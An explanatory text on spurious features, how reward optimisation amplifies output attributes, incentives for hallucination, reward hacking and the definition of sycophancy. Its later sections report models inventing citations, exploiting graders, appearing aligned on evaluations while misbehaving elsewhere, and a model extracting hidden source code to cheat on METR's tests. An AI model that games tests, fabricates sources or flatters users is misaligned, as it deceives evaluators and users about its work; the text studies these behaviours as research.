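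Some words, such as "not", fall between these cases. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) sorts features by the probability that removing the feature would change the answer (necessity) and the probability that adding it would produce the answer (sufficiency). The token on the X-ray is neither necessary nor sufficient. The word "not" is necessary in "not good", because deleting it changes the answer from negative to positive, but it isn't sufficient, because adding "not" to a review doesn't reliably make it negative. A model that ignored "not" would make mistakes, and so would one that treated it as proof of a bad review.

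The third definition, which is the most useful for explaining a model's output, depends on the task. A *spurious feature* predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to it in the intended task. The same feature can therefore be spurious for one task and a normative reason for an answer in another. The token is spurious if the task is to report what the lungs look like. But if the task is to estimate how likely a patient is to be ill, the hospital is real evidence, and a doctor who knew that the rates were 34% and 1% ought to use it.

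This definition requires someone to say what the task is. Bell and Wang point out that developers usually have only a loose idea of the function they want a model to learn, and that specifying it exactly is practically impossible. Software can help find candidate correlations, as *UNMASK* (2026) does for text classifiers, but a person still has to decide which are irrelevant to the task. That decision is easy for a question about a capital city, because how often a city appears near a country's name has no bearing on whether it is the capital, though Kang and Choi found that such counts often give the right answer.

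### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked for shortcuts that language models learn from the grammatical pattern of a prompt, which are less obvious than shortcuts based on names that occur together. They call a frequent sequence of parts of speech a *syntactic template*. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most training questions with that template are about geography, a model could learn to treat the template as a sign that the answer is a place.

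To control the correlation, Shaib and colleagues built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 types of relation, or *domains*, such as a place's country or a book's author, and each domain had its own template. The wording was deliberately vague, so that only the grammar could indicate the domain. For example, one sentence linked its subject to a country with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They then fine-tuned open, pretrained OLMo-2 models of three sizes.

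They tested each model with five kinds of wording. The examples below are simpler than the actual training sentences. The scores are for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, first with the template from the fact's domain, then with one from another domain.

| Wording | Example | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.43 |
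| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The main result is the fall from 0.92 to 0.51 on cross-domain prompts. Such a prompt might ask for Paris's country using a sentence pattern that appeared in training only with genres of creative works. Unfamiliar wording can't easily explain the fall, because the model had seen the pattern many times with other kinds of fact. Synonyms also introduced new words, but they barely lowered the score as long as the template stayed the same. The template is therefore an input cause of the answers. Larger models did no better, and the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 0.94 to 0.40.

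The antonym row suggests that grammar can outweigh meaning, since the model gave the expected answer 90% of the time even when it no longer fit the question. But the test is a little unfair, because a question like "Where is Paris undefined?" has no correct answer, and "France" may be the most sensible reply.

The disfluent row is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. These prompts keep the sequence of parts of speech but fill it with random words, and the score drops to 0.22. A model that used only the template and the name would have scored much higher. Shaib and colleagues open with an example in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but such answers were the exception in this experiment. The template seems to affect the answer mainly when the sentence is otherwise well formed.

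Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, using prompts from FlanV2, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. FlanV2 fits its examples into fixed templates, so it could create the same correlation. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain with synonyms, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Llama-4-Maverick's score hardly changed on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, which the researchers interpret as a sign of memorisation.

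They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. Without that confirmation, nobody can say that a correlation in FlanV2 caused the fall. They also did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

The second experiment has another problem. The researchers didn't know which templates a model had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it didn't. A model that was only sensitive to wording would then score higher on synonyms of the prompts it had got right than on synonyms of those it had got wrong, even if it didn't link templates to subjects. The experiment with the purpose-built training set doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

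### Why training finds simple features first

Many different rules can fit the same training data. The question is why training so often arrives at one that uses the spurious feature.

Sometimes a spurious feature adds information. A chest X-ray can be hard to read, so a network that also uses which hospital an image came from will make fewer errors on images from the hospitals in its training data. Any method that minimises training error will use that feature. But networks also rely on spurious features when the intended feature alone would give a perfect score, and that needs a different explanation.

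One explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between two classes needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The fewer the pieces, the simpler the feature. In telling white swans from bears, colour is a simple feature that works except on polar bears. Shape needs a more complicated boundary but gives almost perfect accuracy.

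In one experiment, researchers made each image by joining a picture of a handwritten digit to a picture of a vehicle. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. To find out which half a network used, they randomised one half at a time across the test images. The network did no better than guessing when the digits were randomised, but did just as well as before when the vehicles were, so it had ignored the vehicles completely.

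Networks preferred simple features even when this made them less accurate. In an artificial dataset where the simplest feature could predict the class correctly at most 95% of the time and the complex features could do so every time, networks relied on the simplest one. They were also highly confident in its prediction when the complex features all indicated the other class. Training several networks and combining their outputs did not solve the problem.

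Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to contain features of very different complexity, and they only conjecture that the results hold more widely. Their measure of complexity is also hard to apply to language, because nobody knows how many straight pieces a boundary would need to separate capitals from other cities.

### A worked example

Simplicity bias can't be the whole explanation, because training can favour a spurious feature that is no simpler than the intended one. Nagarajan and colleagues study a case with only two features, both equally easy to use.

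Let the correct label *y* be +1 or −1. The true feature *x*₁ always equals *y*. The spurious feature *x*₂ equals 2*y* in 90% of cases and −2*y* in the other 10%. The model computes a score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Both weights start at zero.

Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In logistic regression the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−*y* × score)), which is large when the score has the wrong sign. At the start every score is zero, so every example has equal influence, and the first step moves each weight by half the average of *y* times its feature (for a step size of 1):

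- for *w*₁, half of 1, which is 0.5;
- for *w*₂, half of (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2), which is half of 1.6, or 0.8.

The table shows what these weights do to examples whose correct label is +1. Those with the label −1 are a mirror image.

| Group | Share | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 1 | 2 | 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 | +1, correct |
| Minority | 10% | 1 | −2 | 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1 | −1, wrong |

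The model is 90% accurate and gets every minority case wrong, although a perfect feature was available from the start. The spurious feature agrees with the label less reliably, but it has more influence on the output because it is larger. Its size counts twice, once in the weight it gains and again when the model multiplies that weight by the feature. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer networks in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2024). Early in training, a spurious feature's contribution to the output grows with its correlation with the label multiplied by the square of its size. Here that gives 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for the spurious feature and 1 for the true one, the same ratio as 1.6 to 0.5 in the table.

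As training continues, the minority cases have the largest losses, so they have more influence on each step. With the same step size, the model classifies them correctly after the ninth step, when the weights are about 1.52 and 0.75. A developer who stopped after five steps would have a model that relied on the shortcut, even though five more steps would have removed all its errors on this data.

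Even then, the spurious feature still affects predictions. Its weight settles near 0.55, where the effects of the majority and minority examples on it balance. The weight on the true feature keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the relative influence of *x*₂ requires roughly squaring the number of steps. In the meantime, an unusually large value of *x*₂ could still reverse a prediction.

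Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause of reliance *statistical skew*, meaning that one group has many more examples than the other. They prove that the stronger the correlation, the more slowly the spurious feature loses influence. To isolate the effect in neural networks, they first made a dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with a spurious feature that matched the label and once with one that didn't. Then they duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained nothing new, yet networks trained on the second dataset relied more on the spurious feature.

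### When more training does not help

With unlimited time, gradient descent in this example would approach the *maximum-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights (measured by √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)) that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This solution, *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, ignores the spurious feature. The model's reliance on that feature is therefore temporary, though it may last a long time in practice.

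A small change to the data makes it permanent. Suppose the true feature is sometimes faint, with *x*₁ = 0.2*y* instead of *y*, as when an X-ray shows only a slight shadow. Faint cases are uncommon, so the large majority group has some, but the small minority group happens to have none. The model could still classify every case correctly with the true feature alone, but it would need *w*₁ = 5 to give the faint cases a score of 1.

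Using the spurious feature allows much smaller weights. The faint majority cases require 0.2*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ to be at least 1, and the minority cases require the same of *w*₁ − 2*w*₂. The smallest weights that satisfy both are *w*₁ = 1.67 and *w*₂ = 0.33, with a total size of about 1.7 instead of 5. This is now the maximum-margin solution, so further training moves the model towards the shortcut. This solution classifies every training example correctly, but it misclassifies a faint minority case, which training did not include. With *x*₁ = 0.2 and *x*₂ = −2, the score is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, when it should be positive.

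This is *geometric skew*. The minority group is easier to fit using the true feature alone than the whole dataset is, because a few examples rarely include the hardest ones. The cheapest rule uses the shortcut for the majority and needs the true feature only to handle the few exceptions. If *r* is the size of the weights needed for the minority divided by the size needed for all the data, both without the spurious feature, then for a spurious feature of size 1 Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

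1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w*(spurious) ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

As the exceptions become rarer, *r* approaches 0 and the weight must be close to 1 or higher. When the minority is as hard to fit as the whole, *r* is 1 and the weight is at most 0.

The argument assumes that larger datasets need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this on two standard image datasets. They did not explain it, but they suspect that larger samples contain harder examples. They also proved that linear models do not rely on the spurious feature in this class of tasks if both skews are absent. They do not claim that the two skews explain every failure in more complicated networks.

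Training for longer can slowly reduce the effect of statistical skew. Geometric skew needs different data, in particular more varied exceptions. Copying the existing exceptions would balance the counts but would not add the faint cases that are missing.

### A proof for a harder feature

A linear model can only weight each feature separately, whereas a neural network can also combine features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network that has to learn such a combination while a shortcut is available. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is gradient descent that uses a small batch of examples at each step.

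The task is exclusive-or (XOR). Two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither input alone predicts the label. A third input, the shortcut, equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases, where it has the opposite sign. The remaining inputs are noise.

In the first, very short phase of training, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes on the sign that helps it predict the majority. The weight then grows exponentially. The part of the network that could compute XOR also grows, but it starts much smaller. Soon the output depends almost entirely on the shortcut, and the network is confident and correct on the majority. Examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently barely change its weights. Nearly all the examples are now like this, so there is little left to push the network to learn XOR.

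LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even with roughly as many training examples as it would take to learn XOR without the shortcut. So besides being learned first, the shortcut prevents the network from learning XOR from that many examples.

The proof requires an extreme correlation, in which the minority's share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough fixed share, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly. It also kept the shortcut, with separate sets of units carrying the two rules. For a simplified network with one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority's share of the examples. The rate is about 0.40 when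 that share is 10% and 0.09 when it is 1%, so the network learns XOR much more slowly when the minority is smaller.

These theorems describe networks far smaller than a language model, so they apply to one only by analogy. They do fit the findings of Shaib and colleagues, whose training set had only one template per domain. With no exceptions, nothing in the data separated the template from the subject, which may be why a larger model did no better. Models can also learn shortcuts from rewards, not just from correct answers in a dataset, as when agents in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) learned to associate irrelevant cues with particular tools.

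### Confident errors

A shortcut can affect how confident a model is as well as what it answers. Many methods for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) look for signs of uncertainty. If a model has no information about someone's birthplace, it might spread its probability over many cities, and a detector can flag the answer. But if the person's surname strongly suggests one city, the model may put most of its probability there, and the detector can miss the guess.

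Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with 20,000 invented people. Each had a name and six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. The surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. Wang and colleagues trained small language models on half of these people and tested several detectors. Some detectors measured the spread of the model's probabilities, and others used its internal activations. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most did badly when it was 0.9.

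When ρ is 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right for at least nine in ten people the model has never encountered. A model that was 90% confident in such guesses would be well calibrated, because its confidence would match its accuracy. But it would be just as confident when the guess was wrong. Its confidence would reflect how reliable the surname is in general, while the detector has to determine whether the model has any information about this particular person.

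Wang and colleagues also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ increased, the models more often failed to give that answer when they should have, and they recalled fewer facts about the people they had learned about. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

The researchers could not set the correlation in existing models, so they took questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and measured how often the names in a question and the names in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The greater this overlap, the higher the models' stated confidence and the more often they gave the same answer over ten attempts. This held for several models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5. On the two open models that allowed a wider range of tests, most detectors were barely better than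 chance for the questions with the greatest overlap.

This part of the evidence is weaker. Overlap is only a rough measure of spurious association, since two names can also occur together because of a real and relevant connection. The experiment with invented people changed the overlap and measured how confidence changed, but nobody did that here. Questions with high overlap may also differ in other ways, such as having wrong answers that are very close to the right one.

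A mathematical model gives some reason to expect the same problem elsewhere. Wang and colleagues study kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from nearby training points. In some regions of their data, 99% of the points have the same label. If the method generalises well, it will be confident about every new point in those regions, including the exceptions, so a detector with a fixed confidence threshold can't pick them out. Detection is trivial if the method only memorises its training data, because it then has no confidence in any point it hasn't seen, but that also makes it useless for new cases. The results extend to very wide neural networks under special assumptions, which may not hold for the language models people use.

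## Pressure from the training objective

In that experiment the surname led to confident guesses because it usually predicted the right answer. Training can also encourage guessing more directly, by giving confident answers higher scores whatever the question is about. This is an example of *training pressure*, the tendency of an objective to make an attribute more common because outputs with that attribute score better. Attributes include length, tone and the presence of a citation.

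A spurious correlation links a feature of the input to the correct label, as when a metal token on an X-ray predicts pneumonia. Training pressure instead depends on a link between an attribute of the output and the score the output receives. This link is not always a defect, since a grader that accepts only correct solutions creates pressure towards correct solutions.

A spurious correlation can produce training pressure. If the responses that people preferred also tended to be longer, a reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself. Training an assistant on those scores then pushes it towards long responses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that language models acting as judges favour longer responses even when these contain errors, and often grade fluent falsehoods as correct.

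Training pressure can also make a model rely on a spurious feature. If every training passage mentions the capital most often, even a grader that makes no mistakes will reward the model for answering by counting mentions.

### How a reward changes the outputs

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive an exact formula for how much a reward raises an attribute. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They focus mainly on agreement with users, but the formula holds for any attribute.

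Developers usually want a higher reward without moving the model too far from where it started. For a given prompt, the aim is to choose new probabilities π for the possible responses that maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from them. The number β is the strength of optimisation. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

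At the maximum, the quantity *r*(*y*) − (1/β) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must be the same for every response *y*, where *r*(*y*) is the response's reward. If it were higher for one response than another, shifting a little probability to the first would improve the total. Rearranging gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*.

*Z* is the average of e^(β*r*) over the starting model's outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each response's old probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

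Now let *g* be 1 for responses that have the attribute and 0 for the rest, so that the average of *g* is the share of responses with the attribute. Writing E₀ for an average under the starting model, the new share is E₀[*g* e^(β*r*)] / *Z*. Subtracting the old share, E₀[*g*], gives

new share − old share = (E₀[*g* e^(β*r*)] − E₀[*g*] × E₀[e^(β*r*)]) / *Z*.

The expression in brackets is the covariance of *g* and e^(β*r*) under the starting model. It is positive when responses with the attribute have a higher average weight than responses without it. Since *Z* is always positive, optimisation makes the attribute more common exactly when this covariance is positive.

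Suppose 20% of a model's outputs cite a source, and those outputs receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0. At strength 1, an output with a citation has a weight of e (about 2.718), and the others have a weight of 1.

- *Z* is 0.2 × 2.718 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.344.
- The covariance is 0.2 × 2.718 − 0.2 × 1.344, or 0.275.
- The share rises by 0.275 / 1.344, or 0.205, from 20% to about 40%.

At strength 2 the weight is e², about 7.39, and the share reaches about 65%.

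Developers can also optimise for reward without changing the model. In *best-of-N* selection, they generate several responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest reward. With four samples, the returned response lacks a citation only if all four do. The probability of that is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so about 59% of returned responses have citations.

The formula gives the direction of change, but not what the reward model responds to. If responses with citations also use more semicolons, rewarding citations will raise the number of semicolons even though semicolons have no effect on the score. To find out whether the reward model responds to semicolons, a researcher would have to add or remove only the semicolons and score the response again.

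Shapira and colleagues tested whether such differences in reward predict the effect of optimisation. For each prompt, in which a user states a false belief, they instructed a model to write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-N selection to another model's responses. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing had scored higher and less common on the rest, as the measured rewards predicted.

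### Why the attribute must already occur

For an attribute that a response either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in share = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*,

where *p* is the starting share and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of responses with and without the attribute. If *p* is zero, the change is zero however large the reward would have been, because multiplying a probability of zero by any weight leaves it at zero.

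A very rare attribute can still spread, but only under strong optimisation. If one output in a million has it, and the rewards are again 1 and 0, optimisation of strength 1 raises the share to fewer than three in a million. Raising it to half of all outputs takes a strength of about 13.8. Real reinforcement learning has a related limit. A model receives rewards only for responses it generates, so a type of response that never comes up in training is never rewarded.

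The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also means that optimisation has little effect on attributes that nearly all responses share. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model almost always gives the correct answer, whatever the user believes, there is little agreement with errors for optimisation to amplify.

This result assumes that training can set the probabilities for one prompt without affecting any other. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one kind of prompt can introduce an attribute on other prompts where it was absent. In the divisor experiment, for example, a model trained to confirm users' correct answers began confirming wrong ones.

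### Why guessing pays

When developers select models by their test scores, they favour whatever the grading rules reward. Most benchmarks reward guessing, because they score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading the best response is never to abstain, as long as some possible answer is correct. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday is right about one time in 365, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know", which always scores zero.

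*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a slightly more cautious claim. In a multiple-choice test, even a model with no relevant information does better by guessing at random than by not answering. In an open-ended test, the possible answers may be endless, so the model needs at least a slight hint of the right one to gain from guessing. In both cases, the chance of a point is a reason to answer, but it isn't evidence for the particular answer given.

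Penalising errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores zero. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points. Multiplying by 1 − *t* reduces this to *p* − *t*, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.)

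| Probability of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Benchmarks can favour guessing even when their scores are not used as rewards in training, because developers choose data, network designs and training methods partly by how well the resulting models score. Best-of-N selection similarly favours an attribute through the choice of responses. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below an answer with minor errors.

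Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how this can discourage an improvement. They used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to test a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they conflict. With the safeguard, GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. If each wrong answer lost the model one point, the average score would rise from 0.05 to 0.28.

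### False statements that guessing does not explain

Models produce falsehoods before anyone grades them, so grading can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. In an obituary, a date usually follows the words "was born on". A base model with no information about the person will still give most of its probability to dates, because "I don't know" is unlikely to come next. Sampling from those probabilities produces a specific date that is probably wrong. Pretraining therefore favours plausible details even without any reward for confidence.

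Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens for facts that follow no pattern, using a method of Alan Turing's. If many facts in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others, and the share that appears once estimates how much is missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This ignores some small corrections and assumes the model is well calibrated, as pretraining tends to make it. Capitals appear many times in training text, so the argument predicts no such errors for them and would not explain why a model names Sydney as Australia's capital.

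Kalai and colleagues use grading to explain why later training fails to remove hallucination, not why hallucination arises.

Errors can also occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP", which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Because the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to R1 being a better model for the task, not to the penalty for guessing.

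In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the more radical objection that hallucination is inevitable in the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer has to continue the text, and on their view it has no internal sign of whether a continuation is true. Rewards could change its style but not give it that information. As evidence, they report that in their own experiments, an external checker prevented all false answers by comparing a model's claims with a database and blocking those it couldn't confirm.

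The experiments show that checking works when a suitable database exists, but not that it is the only method that could work. A model can also continue a text with "I don't know", so having to produce text doesn't force it to produce a falsehood. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write this, but only as one more pattern of words. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's activations helped predict whether its answers were accurate, which counts against the claim that a model has no internal sign of accuracy.

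A weaker version of the objection has better support. Rewarding abstention helps only if the model can tell which answers it is likely to get wrong. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models from 2025 how they would score each question. The models abstained more often when errors carried larger penalties. But with penalties equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four had average scores below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. Earlier training may have left a habit of guessing that the instructions did not fully override. The models may also have been unable to tell which of their answers were likely to be wrong. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

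### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what developers want. *Over-optimisation* occurs when stronger optimisation keeps raising the proxy but lowers the quality it stands for.

The formula for new probabilities shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of a model's responses are good, with a reward and true quality of 0.5 each. Another 19.8% are poor and get zero for both. The remaining 0.2% exploit a flaw in the reward model and get a reward of 4, although their true quality is zero.

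| Strength | Good | Poor | Exploits | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 81% | 12% | 7% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 26% | 2% | 72% | 2.99 | 0.13 |

At strength 1, quality improves very slightly because good responses replace poor ones. At strength 2, the exploits dominate, with a weight of e⁸ (about 2,981). A developer who saw only the reward would think training had gone very well.

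The example also shows why an attribute's average reward can be misleading. The poor responses and the exploits together have an average reward of only 0.04, compared with 0.5 for good responses. Weak optimisation makes the two groups together slightly less common, but strong optimisation makes them much more common because a few of these responses have extremely high rewards. Shapira and colleagues note that such rare, high-reward responses can reverse the direction of change.

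*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy scores well on a proxy while doing worse on the objective behind it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) takes this definition from Skalse and colleagues and applies it to invented references. A false citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check it.

Naboulsi put 900 questions about American court cases, scientific papers and medicine to twelve versions of open models at different stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training (everything after pretraining) to 56.7% after it. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained versions than in the base models. Asking for longer answers had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

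Naboulsi trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed, to see what an inattentive grader would reward. The model scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

But one of Naboulsi's main predictions failed. The questions had well-known sources, real but obscure sources, or no sources at all. He expected post-training to increase invented citations most where the pressure to invent them was greatest, and it did not. Ordinary instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model trained to do as users ask may produce citations on request whether or not it can recall any. As Naboulsi says, proving that the reward is the cause would require changing the reward during training.

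An experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), which Naboulsi describes, comes closer. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on 80 tasks chosen because their grading could be exploited. The model then showed misaligned behaviour in settings far from those tasks, yet on many standard evaluations it appeared as well aligned as before. The result shows that rewarding exploits can have wide effects, but because the researchers deliberately chose exploitable tasks, it doesn't measure how often ordinary training has them.

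Opportunities for hacking are common, at least in tests. Naboulsi also cites an audit by Zhong and colleagues (2026), which found that models could exploit 16% of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks. In a study by Ren and colleagues (2026), models reached correct answers to science and mathematics questions by invalid shortcuts, such as trying possible answers instead of deriving one. The rate rose from 2.2% on the easiest benchmarks to 37.4% on the hardest. A grader that checked only the final answer would give these solutions full marks.

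Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

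| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That interval is so wide because discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

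METR observed cheating during a test but did not investigate which part of training produced it. If training used similar tasks and graders missed the exploits, it would have encouraged cheating, but this is conjecture. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the prompt may be one of the causes.

### Does pressure explain a single output?

The covariance formula applies to shares of outputs, so it can explain why 40% of a model's responses contain a citation instead of 20%, but not why a particular response contains one.

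With best-of-N selection, a developer can easily find part of the reason a user received a response with a particular feature. Suppose the developer generates four responses and returns one with a citation. Without selection, the user would have received the first response, so the developer can check whether that one had a citation. In the example where 20% of responses have one, the first response lacks a citation in about 66% of such cases, and in those cases the user received a citation only because of the selection. But selection explains only why the user received this response and not another. The model wrote the citation before the reward model scored the response, so the reward can't explain why the model wrote it.

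Reinforcement learning is different because it changes the weights. Rewards for earlier responses helped set the weights that produced the current response, so they can be structuring causes of it, just as wiring a thermostat is a structuring cause of tonight's heating.

It is still hard to say whether this response would have had a citation without the training. At strength 1, the share of responses with a citation doubles from 20% to 40%, which suggests that training caused about half of the citations. This assumes that every response that would have had a citation before training still has one afterwards. A researcher might try to check a single case by running the old and new models with the same random numbers. But the result can depend on how the sampling procedure turns those numbers into words, and there may be no uniquely correct way to match one model's outputs with the other's.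 Training's effect on the probability of a citation does not depend on how the outputs are matched.

Saying that training made an output more likely is still a causal explanation in the sense used here, if changing the reward would have changed that probability. But it leaves out what was specific to the occasion when a single output was produced. For example, the user may have asked for sources, and the trained network may respond to such requests by producing references whether or not it can recall real ones. A full explanation would also have to include the user's request and the mechanism that responded to it.

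No reward model is running when a model answers in ordinary use, although the word "pressure" can also suggest that something is pushing it towards a high score. The effects of past rewards are in the weights. Rewards can produce a habit in a model that doesn't represent rewards at all, so the habit alone isn't enough to show that it does. Qi and colleagues describe their model as seeking reward, partly because its written reasoning often discussed how its work would be graded. Naboulsi declines to describe the models in his study that way because he observed only their behaviour.

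## What sycophancy is and how it is measured

A model may also learn in training to agree with users. *Sycophancy* means shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants by more than the user's statement justifies as evidence. In the Sydney example, the user's opinion is only weak evidence against a well-documented fact.

In everyday use, "sycophancy" implies a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word to ancient Greece and point out that its historical sense assumes calculated insincerity for personal gain. Under the definition used here, researchers compare a model's output with what the evidence supports, so they don't need to decide whether the model has a motive.

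### Agreement that is not sycophantic

Politeness affects how a model words an answer, not which answer it gives. "That's a common guess, but the capital is Canberra" is polite without being sycophantic.

Deferring to a knowledgeable user can be justified. If a nurse says which admission form her ward uses, a model should probably accept this, because her statement is new evidence from someone in a much better position to know.

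Adapting to a user's taste is also not sycophancy. When someone asks for a recipe without coriander, their wishes help determine which recipe is best. The model would be sycophantic if it let the user's wishes affect its answer to a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on them, such as whether last week's leftovers are safe to eat.

A model may also repeat a word merely because it appears in the prompt. For example, it may name Sydney as Australia's capital after a prompt wrongly says so. To check for this, a researcher can compare the model's answers after "I think it's Sydney" and "I don't think it's Sydney". If both make the model equally more likely to answer Sydney, it is responding to the name rather than the user's opinion.

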